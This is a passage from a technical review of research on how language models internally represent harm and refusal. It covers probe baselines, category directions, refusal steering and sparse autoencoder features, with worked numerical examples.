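The advantage was less consistent on OR-Bench, which has 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that its moderation labeled safe, and 655 that it labeled toxic. The probes' AUCs were 0.75, 0.67, 0.70 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier, so the lead for the Llama model was only 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of the safe prompts but no more than 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so a test whose harmless prompts were all ordinary instructions would have missed this high false-positive rate.

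Thresholds transferred poorly. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Tsatsos also applied the probes unchanged to newer models trained from the same base models. AUC on OR-Bench never fell by more than 0.015, but on one group of these models the false-alarm rate rose to 38–68%.

### Keywords and ciphers

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that detect requests about biological and chemical weapons. Earlier probes raised false alarms on harmless scientific conversations, even though their training data included plenty of harmless text from the same field. A few technical terms could determine a probe's output. Requiring evidence from several parts of a conversation helped, but long professional discussions still caused problems.

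The same study has some of the best evidence that probes detect more than the literal characters in a prompt. The researchers encoded prompts in five simple ciphers. At first the probe's AUC was about 0.6, because the model could not read the ciphers. After they fine-tuned the model to read them, the same probe reached an AUC of up to 0.99 without retraining. It must have been using something the model recovered by decoding, but that could still have been a keyword, since a model that decodes a message may represent the same dangerous words as it would in plain text.

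### Transfer between kinds of harm

A probe might also transfer from one kind of harm to another. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) tested this for AI agents, using unsafe tool use and harmful content as the two kinds. Both came from the same benchmark and shared a format and a pool of harmless examples, so format differences could not explain the results.

A classifier trained on one kind of harm might transfer to the other just by learning what unsafe examples have in common. Before training the classifiers, the experimenters therefore removed the direction that separated all unsafe examples from harmless ones. Each classifier then had an AUC of 0.75–0.78 on its own kind of harm and 0.30–0.37 on the other.

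The first result suggests that hidden states contain something specific to each kind of unsafe example. The second is less dramatic than it looks. Suppose the removed direction was the difference between the unsafe and harmless means, and the two unsafe groups were equally large. Removing it would make the unsafe average match the harmless average. If tool-use examples then averaged 1 above the harmless average on some new direction, content examples would have to average 1 below it. An AUC under 0.5 on the other kind would therefore follow largely from the arithmetic.

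### The controls a probe study needs

The most useful control is a set of matched pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless prompt that are similar in topic and sentence form. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) built such pairs for all 11 categories of CatQA. The pairs need to be in the training data as well as the test data, because otherwise nothing in training discourages the probe from relying on sentence form.

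Researchers also have to decide how to score the pairs. Suppose the harmful and harmless prompts score 0.9 and 0.7 in one pair, and 0.6 and 0.4 in another. The harmful prompt scores higher in both pairs, but no single threshold classifies all four prompts correctly. A threshold of 0.65 wrongly flags the harmless prompt in the first pair and misses the harmful one in the second. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found this kind of overlap in 70 pairs of requests on the same topics. One probe for a Llama model, using the threshold from its original training data, blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

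A word-based baseline shows how much of a probe's score can be matched without a language model. It should be trained on the same data as the probe and tested on the same unseen datasets. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) made this comparison for high-stakes conversations, a different target from harm, and the word-based classifier did significantly worse than the probe.

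The baseline also has to be simple, because everything in a hidden state comes from the text, and a powerful enough text classifier can always match the probe. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared probes with language models that read the same chatbot responses. The language models had AUCs above 0.99, and the probes had AUCs of 0.97–0.98. This difference matters for choosing a monitor, but it doesn't show that the probes were relying on wording.

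Unseen datasets need both ordinary harmless prompts and harmless prompts with alarming words, and all of them should resemble the harmful prompts in form. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) combines these controls for a related problem, in which outsiders hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads. It pairs each attack with a matching version that has no hidden instructions, adds harmless text that resembles an attack, and compares the probes with a classifier that sees only the text.

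### How much readability can establish

With these controls, a probe's success is evidence that hidden states contain information about harm beyond simple word patterns. Tsatsos's results on XSTest support this for four models, although his results on OR-Bench show that the amount of this information varies with the model and the test set. Without the controls, a high score shows only that two collections of prompts differ in some way that hidden states preserve. A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a probe trained on better examples might find it.

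Even Tsatsos's results concern harm in general. XSTest's labels record what a well-calibrated model should refuse, and OR-Bench's come from its own moderation process, so neither set follows one organisation's rule on hate or fraud. Testing a hate category would require pairs of posts split by a particular rule, such as one that attacks someone with a slur and one that condemns the same slur. A simple word-based classifier was already consistent on most of the Hindi-English pairs described earlier, so a hate probe would have to do clearly better than such a classifier on pairs from a source that neither was trained on.

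## Whether harm categories have their own directions

The second test of correspondence is whether each category is distinct in the hidden states. Researchers usually find a direction for each category and compare the directions. The results depend heavily on which harmless prompts they use as a baseline. In one comparison, 55 kinds of harm looked almost like a single kind when the harmless prompts were unrelated, but some categories had a component of their own when the prompts were closely matched.

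### One component for 55 kinds of harm

Shah and colleagues took the weights of each of their 55 probes as the direction for one CatQA subcategory, such as racial hate, employment scams or tax planning. They then used singular value decomposition to find how many separate directions the 55 amount to. This method finds the line that comes closest to the whole set, then the closest line at right angles to it, and so on. Each line, or component, has a singular value $s_k$, and $s_k^2$ is the part of the directions' total squared length that lies along it.

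The effective rank $K$ is the smallest number of components that cover a chosen share $\tau$ of the total:

$$K = \min\left\{m : \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{m} s_k^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k^2} \ge \tau\right\}$$

Suppose there are three components, with singular values 10, 2 and 1. Their squares are 100, 4 and 1, which add up to 105. The first component accounts for 100/105, or 95.2%, of the total, so the effective rank is 1 at a threshold of 95%. At a threshold of 99% it is 2, because the first two components together account for 104/105, or 99.05%.

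The 95% figure reported earlier for Llama 3.1 8B means the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. Shah and colleagues conclude that harmfulness occupies a space with very few dimensions. In a Qwen model of similar size, one component met only lower thresholds.

Harm directions can differ more than a 95% share suggests. If 5% of a direction's squared length lies outside the main component, the part outside is about 22% as long as the whole direction, because $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$. Only that part distinguishes one kind of harm from another. For example, if the hate direction is $(0.975, 0.22, 0)$ and the fraud direction is $(0.975, 0, 0.22)$, the first number in a prompt's hidden state adds the same amount to both scores, so only the other two can determine which score is higher.

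Shah and colleagues also checked whether related subcategories had similar directions. They clustered the directions and compared the clusters with CatQA's 11 categories using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for those that match no better than chance. The index averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072. The direction for racial hate was therefore probably no closer to the one for religious intolerance than to the one for tax planning.

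The words that activated the probes were not very specific either. Shah and colleagues ranked words from a toxicity dataset by how strongly each probe responded to them. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their top ten words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the".

Despite these results, the model may still have information about categories. Each probe learned from only about eight harmful prompts, so accidents of wording could easily hide small differences between categories. The probes also shared more than one direction. After Shah and colleagues removed the original directions and retrained the probes, the new probes also had a main component in common, which accounted for at least 84% of their squared length in every layer. The harmful prompts therefore seem to have differed from the harmless ones in at least two ways that most subcategories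 shared, and neither difference is necessarily harm.

### How a shared baseline makes categories look alike

All 55 probes used ordinary Alpaca prompts as their baseline, so every direction could reflect anything that distinguishes CatQA as a whole from Alpaca, such as CatQA's question form.

Suppose the hidden states for hate prompts average $(10, 1, 0)$ and those for fraud prompts average $(10, 0, 1)$. The two averages have a cosine similarity of $100/101$, or about 0.99. Suppose also that harmless prompts with the same topics and sentence forms average $(10, 0, 0)$. Subtracting this harmless average leaves $(0, 1, 0)$ for hate and $(0, 0, 1)$ for fraud, which have a cosine similarity of 0. The large first coordinate was unrelated to harm, since the harmless prompts had it too.

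Subtracting the average of unrelated harmless prompts barely lowers the cosine. If Alpaca prompts average $(2, 0, 0)$, the differences are $(8, 1, 0)$ and $(8, 0, 1)$, and their cosine is still 0.98. The baseline affects probe weights in a similar way, although they are not differences of means. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, a linear probe that starts from zero weights takes its first gradient descent step exactly along the difference of means.

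Small samples add to the problem. If all 55 probes used the same ten Alpaca prompts as a baseline, some of the similarity between their directions could arise without any shared concept of harm. For example, if 56 groups of ten prompts were drawn at random from the same source, subtracting one group's average from the averages of the other 55 would give 55 directions that reflect only chance. These directions would still have a cosine of about 0.5 with each other, because each includes the same chance variation from the baseline group. A single component would cover about 51% of their squared length, which is well short of 95%.

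*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) describes a consistent offset of hidden states from the origin and recommends subtracting it. The offset can make arbitrary groups look alike. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), an algorithm sorted a small model's hidden states into clusters without using any categories. The average cosine between cluster centres was 0.362, and it fell to 0.002 after the experimenters subtracted the overall average.

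In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) measured how the baseline affects the vectors for 136 mathematical concepts. Mathematics is useful here because definitions settle which concepts are related. With the same baseline texts for every concept, the average cosine between concept vectors was roughly 0.7–0.8. A baseline closer to the concepts made little difference. In one model, replacing texts on subjects such as cooking and law with general mathematical texts lowered the average only from 0.80 to 0.73.

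Gangloff then subtracted the average over all the concepts instead, and the mean cosine fell to about 0. This kind of centring forces the fall, so the fall is not itself evidence that the concepts are distinct. If $n$ vectors of equal length add up to zero, their average cosine is always $-1/(n-1)$, which is $-0.007$ for 136 concepts.

Better evidence comes from testing whether texts about a concept score higher on a broader concept that includes it than on an unrelated one. Every group is a monoid, for example, so texts about groups should score higher on "monoid" than on "metric space". The AUC for this test was 0.62–0.78 with a shared baseline and 0.90–0.91 after centring, so the shared component had been hiding real structure. But the texts' word statistics reflected how closely concepts were related at least as well as the model's hidden states did. Centring can therefore reveal differences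 between categories, but these may only be differences in vocabulary.

Changing the baseline can also change what a harm probe detects. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, cite an experiment by Schwarz in which a difference-of-means probe had an AUC of 0.996–0.999 when harmful and harmless prompts came from separate sources, but only 0.59–0.69 on matched pairs. The probe's direction apparently represented mostly the difference between sources. Balani and Panda also found that the best layer for their own probe in a Qwen model was layer 13 when the harmless prompts came from Alpaca and layer 23 when they resembled the harmful ones.

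Comparing two categories directly avoids a shared baseline. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied two kinds of prompt that a Gemma model refuses: requests for dangerous instructions and questions about the model's own system prompt. They measured a direction for each kind against neutral factual questions, and the two directions were about 75° apart. They then trained a classifier on the two kinds without the neutral questions, and it separated held-out prompts perfectly.

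Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the separation is not an artefact of the baseline. That seems right, since a shared baseline tends to make directions look more similar. But the comparison used only ten prompts per category, and the topics were very different. Almost any classifier could tell questions about making weapons from questions about a system prompt, so the result doesn't show that the model represents two kinds of harm.

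Matching the topic exactly removes this problem. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) combined each request once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to refuse, then compared the hidden states. They used 100 requests in each of five categories, including copyright, sexual content and deception. They represented each category as a plane and measured the overlap between planes on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical).

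The planes for the five categories overlapped heavily at first. Sharma and colleagues then removed the components most closely related to the decision to comply or refuse. After that, overlap varied widely between pairs of categories, averaging 0.27 in a Gemma model, 0.33 in a Mistral model and 0.67 in a Llama model. These planes represent how the model responds to an instruction, which is different from harmfulness. But the experiment shows that a large shared component can hide differences between categories, and that the overlap remaining after its removal depends on the model.

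Some of the sharing between kinds of harm is probably real. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* and found that the parts of a model that produce harmful output are partly shared across harm types.

### Category residuals from matched pairs

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, from September 2026, Park and colleagues gave each category its own baseline. They built 100 matched pairs for each of CatQA's 11 categories, with 20 pairs from each subcategory. One pair consists of a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis indoors and a request for a similar plan to grow tomatoes. They built another 100 pairs, spread about evenly across the categories, to find the general harm direction.

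They used Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 7–9 billion parameters. For each prompt, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the user's instruction in every layer. The difference of means gives each category's direction $v_c$ and, for the pooled pairs, the general harm direction $v_g$. As a formula, the category residual is:

$$r_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g, \qquad \hat{v}_g = \frac{v_g}{\lVert v_g \rVert}$$

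The residual is therefore at right angles to the general harm direction.

Park and colleagues then tested whether a residual could make a harmless request seem harmful to the model. They told the model what a user wanted, asked whether the request could cause harm, and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". The requests were 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, so the right answer was "No". They added a category residual to the hidden states of the request's tokens at every layer and counted how many more answers were "Certainly".

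Within each model, they scaled every residual to the same length. This was a quarter of the length of the general harm direction in Gemma and Llama, and 0.6 of it in Qwen, because the smaller push had little effect there. The order of the categories can still be compared across all three models, but effect sizes in Qwen can't be compared with those in the other two.

| Effect on harmless requests | Category residuals |
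|---|---|
| Largest in all three models | Hate, harassment and violence; adult content |
| Small | Child abuse; physical harm; illegal activity; privacy violation |
| Weak or near baseline | Malware and viruses; economic harm; fraud and deception; political campaigning; tailored financial advice |

In Qwen, the hate residual raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points, while the illegal activity residual raised it by only 5.1.

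The three models ranked the categories in much the same order. Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, was 0.97 for Gemma and Llama, 0.92 for Gemma and Qwen, and 0.89 for Llama and Qwen. With 11 categories, swapping three pairs of neighbours in a ranking gives a correlation of 0.97 with the original. A second set of 100 harmless requests gave similar results.

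Park and colleagues conclude that some residuals themselves represent harmfulness, while others mainly represent the category's topic. They did not test random directions in this experiment, although a strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model's answers. The weak residuals partly compensate for this omission, because they were as long as the hate residual but hardly changed the answers. The length of the push therefore can't fully explain the hate result.

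Another experiment, which did include random directions, shows how a residual might have its effect. Park and colleagues added a residual at a single layer and measured how closely the hidden states in later layers aligned with the general harm direction. Most residuals increased this alignment more than random directions did, even though the residuals were at right angles to the general harm direction at the layer where they were added. Later layers had apparently turned part of these residuals into the general harm direction.

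This makes the "Certainly" answers harder to interpret. The model may represent a specific idea of why hate is harmful, or it may detect hateful content in one layer and convert that into a general judgement of harm in a later one. Either would make hate distinct at some layer, but only the first would give it a separate kind of harmfulness.

### What a residual may represent

Matched pairs control for topic and sentence form, but the two prompts still have to differ in some of their content. These are examples from four categories:

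| Category | The harmful prompt requests | The harmless prompt requests |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | A post mocking an ethnic group as subhuman | A post celebrating an ethnic group's contributions |
| Adult content | A pornographic screenplay | A romantic drama |
| Political campaigning | An ad that impersonates a candidate to mislead voters | An ad that presents a candidate's positions accurately |
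| Tailored financial advice | A plan to put all of someone's savings into one meme stock | An overview of why diversification reduces risk |

The adult content residual could represent sexual content. Adding it to a recipe request might make the request seem sexual, and the model might then treat sexual requests as potentially harmful. The hate residual could also partly represent a hostile tone, since the harmless prompt in the example is warm. Pairs that include a hostile but permitted prompt, such as a furious film review, would help to separate hostility from hate.

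A residual also depends on which other categories are in the taxonomy. Suppose fraud and economic harm both have the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ and adult content has the direction $(1, 0, 1)$. The first number measures what all harmful prompts share, the second measures dishonesty about money, and the third measures sexual content. The average of the three category directions, which serves as the general harm direction, is $(1, 0.67, 0.33)$. It includes more dishonesty than sexual content because two of the three categories involve dishonesty.

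The residual for adult content is then $(0.14, -0.57, 0.71)$, and the residual for fraud is $(-0.07, 0.29, -0.36)$, which is half as long and points in exactly the opposite direction. The fraud residual's largest component in absolute value is the negative one for sexual content, so it represents "not sexual" more than it represents fraud. If adding the adult content residual pushes a model towards "Certainly", adding the fraud residual should push it towards "No". The model already answers "No" to harmless requests, so adding the fraud residual would seem to have no effect.

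The residuals of 11 categories are not exact opposites, but they should still add up to roughly zero before scaling, because the pooled pairs cover the categories about evenly. CatQA also has a lot of dishonesty and theft, with investment scams under economic harm, phishing under fraud and data theft under privacy violation. Adult content has less in common with the other categories, which could help explain why it stood out and fraud did not. This explanation fits the hate, harassment and violence category less well, because that category overlaps with physical harm and child abuse but still had one of the largest effects.

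The general harm direction isn't unique either. Llorente-Saguer found harm directions in four small models by reading the same layer in two ways. One method used the hidden state at the last token, after the whole instruction. The other took the largest value of each hidden-state dimension across the prompt's tokens. Both directions separated harmful from harmless prompts well, but they were about 73° apart, and removing the last-token direction barely affected detection with the other method.

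If two directions are 73° apart, subtracting the part of one that lies along the other shortens it by about 4%. A residual can therefore be at right angles to one general harm direction and still contain much of another. Park and colleagues measured their general harm direction at the last token of the instruction but added the residuals at all of its tokens, where the model might represent general harm differently. They acknowledge that they tested only three models of similar size, one taxonomy and directions from one token position, and that the results may depend on the task format.

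The question about harm also doesn't test whether a residual separates its category from other kinds of harm, which is the harder test described earlier. Researchers could test this by scoring new matched pairs from every category on the hate residual. If the residual represents hate, it should separate the harmful half from the harmless half much better in hate pairs than in fraud pairs.

### Political campaigning and financial advice

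The five categories with weak residuals include political campaigning and tailored financial advice, which some policies restrict for reasons other than direct harm. OpenAI's October 2025 rules can apply to sensible pension advice and truthful campaign ads even when they hurt nobody. One possible interpretation is that models learn something specific about the harm in hate, but have little to learn about harm in categories whose rules govern who may give advice or what a product is for.

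The other three categories with weak residuals, malware, economic harm and fraud, are a problem for this interpretation. They hurt people directly, and policies restrict them for that reason. A weak residual is therefore not good evidence that a category's rule has a different purpose.

The prompt pairs also don't follow the boundaries of these policies. Both prompts in the campaigning example request a campaign ad, but only one of the ads is deceptive. OpenAI's rule would prohibit both, so the difference between them represents deception, not campaigning. The finance example is closer to a rule about tailored advice, because one prompt asks for a plan for someone's savings and the other for a general explanation. But the plan is also reckless and the explanation is sound, so the prompts differ in the quality of the advice as well as in tailoring.

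This may be partly because Park and colleagues kept a pair only if the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. If a model willingly writes ordinary campaign ads, pairs about campaigning itself would be dropped, leaving mostly pairs that involve more obvious wrongdoing. The two prompts in every remaining pair also differ in whether the model refuses them, and other researchers have found that refusal is partly separate from recognising harm.

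To test for campaigning, researchers could pair a truthful ad for a candidate with a neutral guide to all the candidates' positions. For financial advice, they could pair a sensible plan for one person's savings with equally sensible general guidance. Models would probably answer both prompts in each pair, so researchers would have to drop the selection rule. The MLCommons rule would need a different design because it allows financial advice that comes with a disclaimer. Researchers would keep the user's prompt the same and compare the chatbot's response with and without the disclaimer.

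## Refusal and sparse features compared with policy categories

A policy category pairs a judgement about content with a response to it, and a platform can change one without the other. The two could also be separate inside a model, even though a chatbot that refuses a hateful request seems to judge and respond in one step. If they are separate, a direction that makes the model refuse is not evidence that it represents any particular category. Whether they are separate also matters for the third test of correspondence, which is whether the model uses the category, because the most obvious use of a category is deciding what to refuse.

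### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this separation in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. A chat model receives each request inside a template, which adds a few tokens after the request to mark the end of the user's turn. The researchers recorded hidden states at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template, just before the reply. At both positions, the model can use the whole request.

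Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so most prompts can't show whether a hidden state reflects harm or refusal. The exceptions can. Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They compared these with two reference groups, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. One version of the comparison gives each hidden state $h$ a score:

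$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

Each $\mu$ is the average hidden state of a reference group. Suppose a harmless request that the model refused has a cosine of 0.5 with the first average and 0.7 with the second. Its score is −0.2, so it is closer to the harmless group. The exceptions switched sides between the two tokens:

| Exception | At the end of the request | Just before the reply |
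|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

At the end of the request, hidden states grouped by harmfulness, and just before the reply they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or comply. But Zhao and colleagues point out that the second result could also occur if the model misclassified the harmless requests it refused and the harmful ones it accepted. If it classified a question about killing a Python process as a threat, that error would put the hidden state near those of harmful requests and also lead to the refusal.

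### The reply-inversion test

Steering a model along either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which harm and refusal call for opposite answers. They ask the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. A model that considers the request harmful should answer "Certainly", while refusal corresponds to "No". Park and colleagues later used the same question to test category residuals.

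When the user wanted to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The second result is weak evidence by itself, because the model already answered "No". The slides by Zhao and colleagues include a better test that uses a harmful request, to make a bomb, which the model normally answered with "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". If that direction had strengthened the model's judgement that the request was harmful, the answer should have stayed "Certainly".

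A commenter on the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a real refusal would mean declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the direction brings out words that express refusal, and that the context determines which ones. If the question did not specify the two answers, they expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No". The refusal direction may therefore be partly a direction for negative replies, a much broader category than the refusals that a content policy prescribes.

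In Llama 2, the harm and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. This similarity is less informative than the steering results because the two directions come from different tokens. Llorente-Saguer's two harm directions were about 73° apart just because he read the same layer in two ways.

Zhao and colleagues also report that harm directions may vary by category, while refusal directions are more consistent. Policies have a similar structure, since the MLCommons benchmark gives the same verdict for a violation of any of its 12 rules. The comparison needs care because harm directions also differ by topic unless the harmless prompts cover the same topics as the harmful ones. The model may also represent the topic more strongly at the end of the request than just before its reply.

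Training seems able to change the link between judgement and response. Zhao and colleagues found that further training could change what a model refused with little effect on its internal measure of harm. By contrast, *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that ties the harm and refusal directions more closely together.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons that have little to do with harm, such as missing information. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Four resemble policy categories: hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. These came from SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models should decline. Another four came from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply carry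 out. They covered requests that treat the model as human, incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer, and tasks beyond the model's abilities, such as transcribing audio. The last three came from two general sets of unsafe requests and one set from XSTest.

For each kind, Joad and colleagues averaged the hidden states of 32 prompts that called for refusal and subtracted the average for 32 harmless prompts to get a direction. In their main model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, they measured the hidden states just before the reply. If Zhao and colleagues are right, these directions should reflect refusal more than harm.

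Cosines between the 11 directions were typically 0.4–0.6. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for limited abilities and unclear requests. Here are the cosines for the four policy-like kinds, with two kinds from the second cluster for comparison:

| | Help with crimes | Inappropriate topics | Unqualified advice | Treating the model as human | Incomplete requests |
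|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Help with crimes | | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Inappropriate topics | | | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Unqualified advice | | | | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The policy-like directions are much more similar to each other than the typical figure suggests. They are not identical, because directions from two samples of the same kind were even more similar, with an average cosine of about 0.98. That average is slightly too high for hate speech and advice, because each had a pool of only 50 prompts, so any two samples of 32 shared at least 14.

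Unqualified advice is somewhat closer to the second cluster than the other three policy-like kinds are, with an average cosine of 0.56 with the cluster's four directions, compared with 0.43–0.47 for the others. This makes sense if the model declines to give legal advice partly because it is not a lawyer, a reason that concerns the speaker's qualifications rather than harm in the advice. OpenAI's rule about advice that requires a licence has a similar basis.

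Khindkar and Povarova measured an even larger difference in the same Gemma model, an angle of 75° (a cosine of 0.25) between refusals of dangerous instructions and refusals of questions about the system prompt, although the exact angle is uncertain with so few prompts. Both results suggest that a model's refusals because of harm differ from its refusals for other reasons.

### Whether the clusters reflect datasets

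All four kinds in the second cluster come from CoCoNot, so the cluster could reflect how that dataset's prompts are written. Joad and colleagues argue against this explanation because CoCoNot's unsafe requests joined the safety cluster. But the dataset still seems to matter, since the direction for CoCoNot's unsafe requests had cosines of 0.55–0.72 with the four CoCoNot directions in the second cluster, while the direction for unsafe requests from WildGuardMix, another dataset, had cosines of only 0.13–0.31 with those four.

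The shared baseline probably explains much of this gap. The harmless prompts came from WildGuardMix, so each CoCoNot direction includes whatever distinguishes CoCoNot's prompts from WildGuardMix's. The four SORRY-Bench directions have the same problem, and some of their similarity may come from SORRY-Bench's style. Their cosines with the WildGuardMix direction, for which both sets of prompts came from WildGuardMix, were lower, at 0.51–0.73.

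The directions could also represent subject matter. Joad and colleagues had a language model sort the prompts into 18 subjects and found that every kind of refusal covered many of them. Politics and law, for example, appeared in all 11 kinds. The kinds of refusal therefore don't simply match subjects, though the proportions of subjects differed between them.

The researchers also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but change the reason for refusing, and built new directions from the results. One direction came from unsafe requests rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities. Steering along it increased the number of refusals that cited the model's abilities from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites moved only four to seven refusals towards the intended reason, and two had no such effect. The first result is good evidence that a direction can track the reason for a refusal separately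 from its subject. The smaller effects are harder to interpret because the researchers compared them with the unsteered model, not with the same model steered along the original direction.

### Steering towards refusal

Joad and colleagues then steered models along each direction and counted refusals on 200 prompts, half of them harmful. Before steering, the models refused half the harmful prompts and half the harmless ones. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. Llama and Qwen models gave similar results, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect. The researchers compare the directions to a single control knob that makes the model refuse more.

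The directions look more similar than they are at the highest strength, because refusal rates near 100% leave little room for differences. At 60% of that strength, the seven directions in the safety cluster made Gemma refuse 96–100% of harmless prompts, while the other four made it refuse 47–71%. At 30% of the highest strength, the directions for hate speech, help with crimes and inappropriate topics still had nearly the same effect, making Gemma refuse 60–66% of harmless prompts. The advice direction made it refuse 82%.

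None of the policy-like directions therefore works like a rule for its category. A hate rule should make a model refuse only hateful requests, but steering along the hate direction made Gemma refuse harmless requests in general. The direction could still carry information about hate, because a large push towards refusal can hide a smaller component specific to hate.

The choice of direction did change the refusals. When steered along the advice direction, the model declined to explain how to steal from an old woman and added that it was not a lawyer. Joad and colleagues had a language model sort steered replies by the reason they gave, using 25 prompts per direction. In Gemma, the directions for treating the model as human and for tasks beyond its abilities produced only refusals that cited the model's limits. The four policy-like directions mostly produced refusals that cited safety or ethics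 (72–100%). The reasons therefore distinguished the two clusters better than they distinguished hate from crime or advice. The difference between clusters was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where steering along the direction for treating the model as human most often produced refusals about safety.

Khindkar and Povarova measured a similar change in wording when they added the direction for dangerous instructions to questions about the system prompt, which Gemma was already refusing. Safety-related expressions rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size left the rate at 1.13–2.16. Gemma still refused most of the questions, but now on the grounds that answering would be harmful. Part of the increase may come from stock phrases, because the list of expressions included "I cannot provide". In the reverse experiment, adding the system-prompt direction to dangerous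 requests had a much smaller effect, raising the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75.

Refusal also has borderline cases. Three members of Joad and colleagues' team labelled 450 replies as refusals or not, and all three agreed on 401. In one disputed case, a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, and the model asked what food the friend liked. The automatic classifier used for the steering results counted this as a refusal, so some of the "refusals" produced by steering along the direction for incomplete requests may be ordinary requests for clarification.

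### A shared core and a small tail

Sparse features offer a closer look at what the 11 directions have in common. Joad and colleagues used existing sparse autoencoders for Gemma with 16,384 features in each of three layers. They scored feature $j$ by how much more often it was active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on harmless prompts that it answered:

$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{refused harmful}) - f_j(\text{answered harmless})$$

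Here $f_j$ is the share of prompts on which the feature is active just before the reply. A feature active on 45 of 50 refused prompts and 5 of 50 answered ones scores $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$.

For each of 11 kinds of refusal, the researchers listed the 1,000 highest-scoring features. In the middle layer they studied, 893 features were on all 11 lists, and about 280 more were on only some. They call the 893 a shared core and the others a tail of features tied to particular styles or subjects.

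The kinds of refusal that resemble policy categories had very few unique features. The hate speech list had three and the advice list had seven, compared with 43 for incomplete requests and 53 for tasks beyond the model's abilities. The lists for hate speech and help with crimes shared 951 of their 1,000 features.

The core may be smaller than it appears from these numbers. According to Khindkar and Povarova, an autoencoder of this size for the same layer has about 91 features active at once on average, so it seems unlikely that 1,000 features would be more active on refused prompts at a single token position. If only 300 were, the other 700 places on each list would go to features with a score of zero, most of which are never active at that position. Breaking ties by feature number could then put the same inactive features on every list. Counting only features with positive scores would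 show how much of the overlap is real.

A steering experiment by Joad and colleagues gives better evidence for a core. They averaged the directions of only the ten highest-scoring features for each kind of refusal. Steering Gemma along these averages also increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, while random features had much weaker effects. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found a comparable pattern in Llama 3 with a different method. One dominant direction governed refusal, and several smaller ones represented more specific features.

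A model could distinguish hate from fraud while reading a request and keep little more than a decision to refuse by the time it replies, so a small tail of features just before the reply doesn't show that the model lacks features for hate or fraud. Zhao and colleagues found that information about harm was clearest at the end of the user's request, and Joad and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look for sparse features at that point. Running the same comparison at both tokens would test whether this happens.

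### What single features seem to represent

Joad and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 20 prompts that activated each feature most strongly and asked it to describe what the feature represents. GPT-4 then sorted the features into a few groups and revised its descriptions to fit.

Three features that stood out for hate speech were described as writing ridicule, veiled threats on online platforms, and anonymous threats and smears. None of these descriptions mentions race, religion or any other protected characteristic, although the hate rules of Meta and Llama Guard depend on one. Judging by the descriptions, the features are closer to harassment than to hate speech. They might respond equally to a cruel post about someone's religion and one about someone's haircut.

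Another feature came from the prompts that treat the model as human. GPT-4 first described it as personalised professional advice and then as stock tips tied to a date. The second description overlaps with OpenAI's old category of tailored financial advice, but it would leave out advice about a pension plan.

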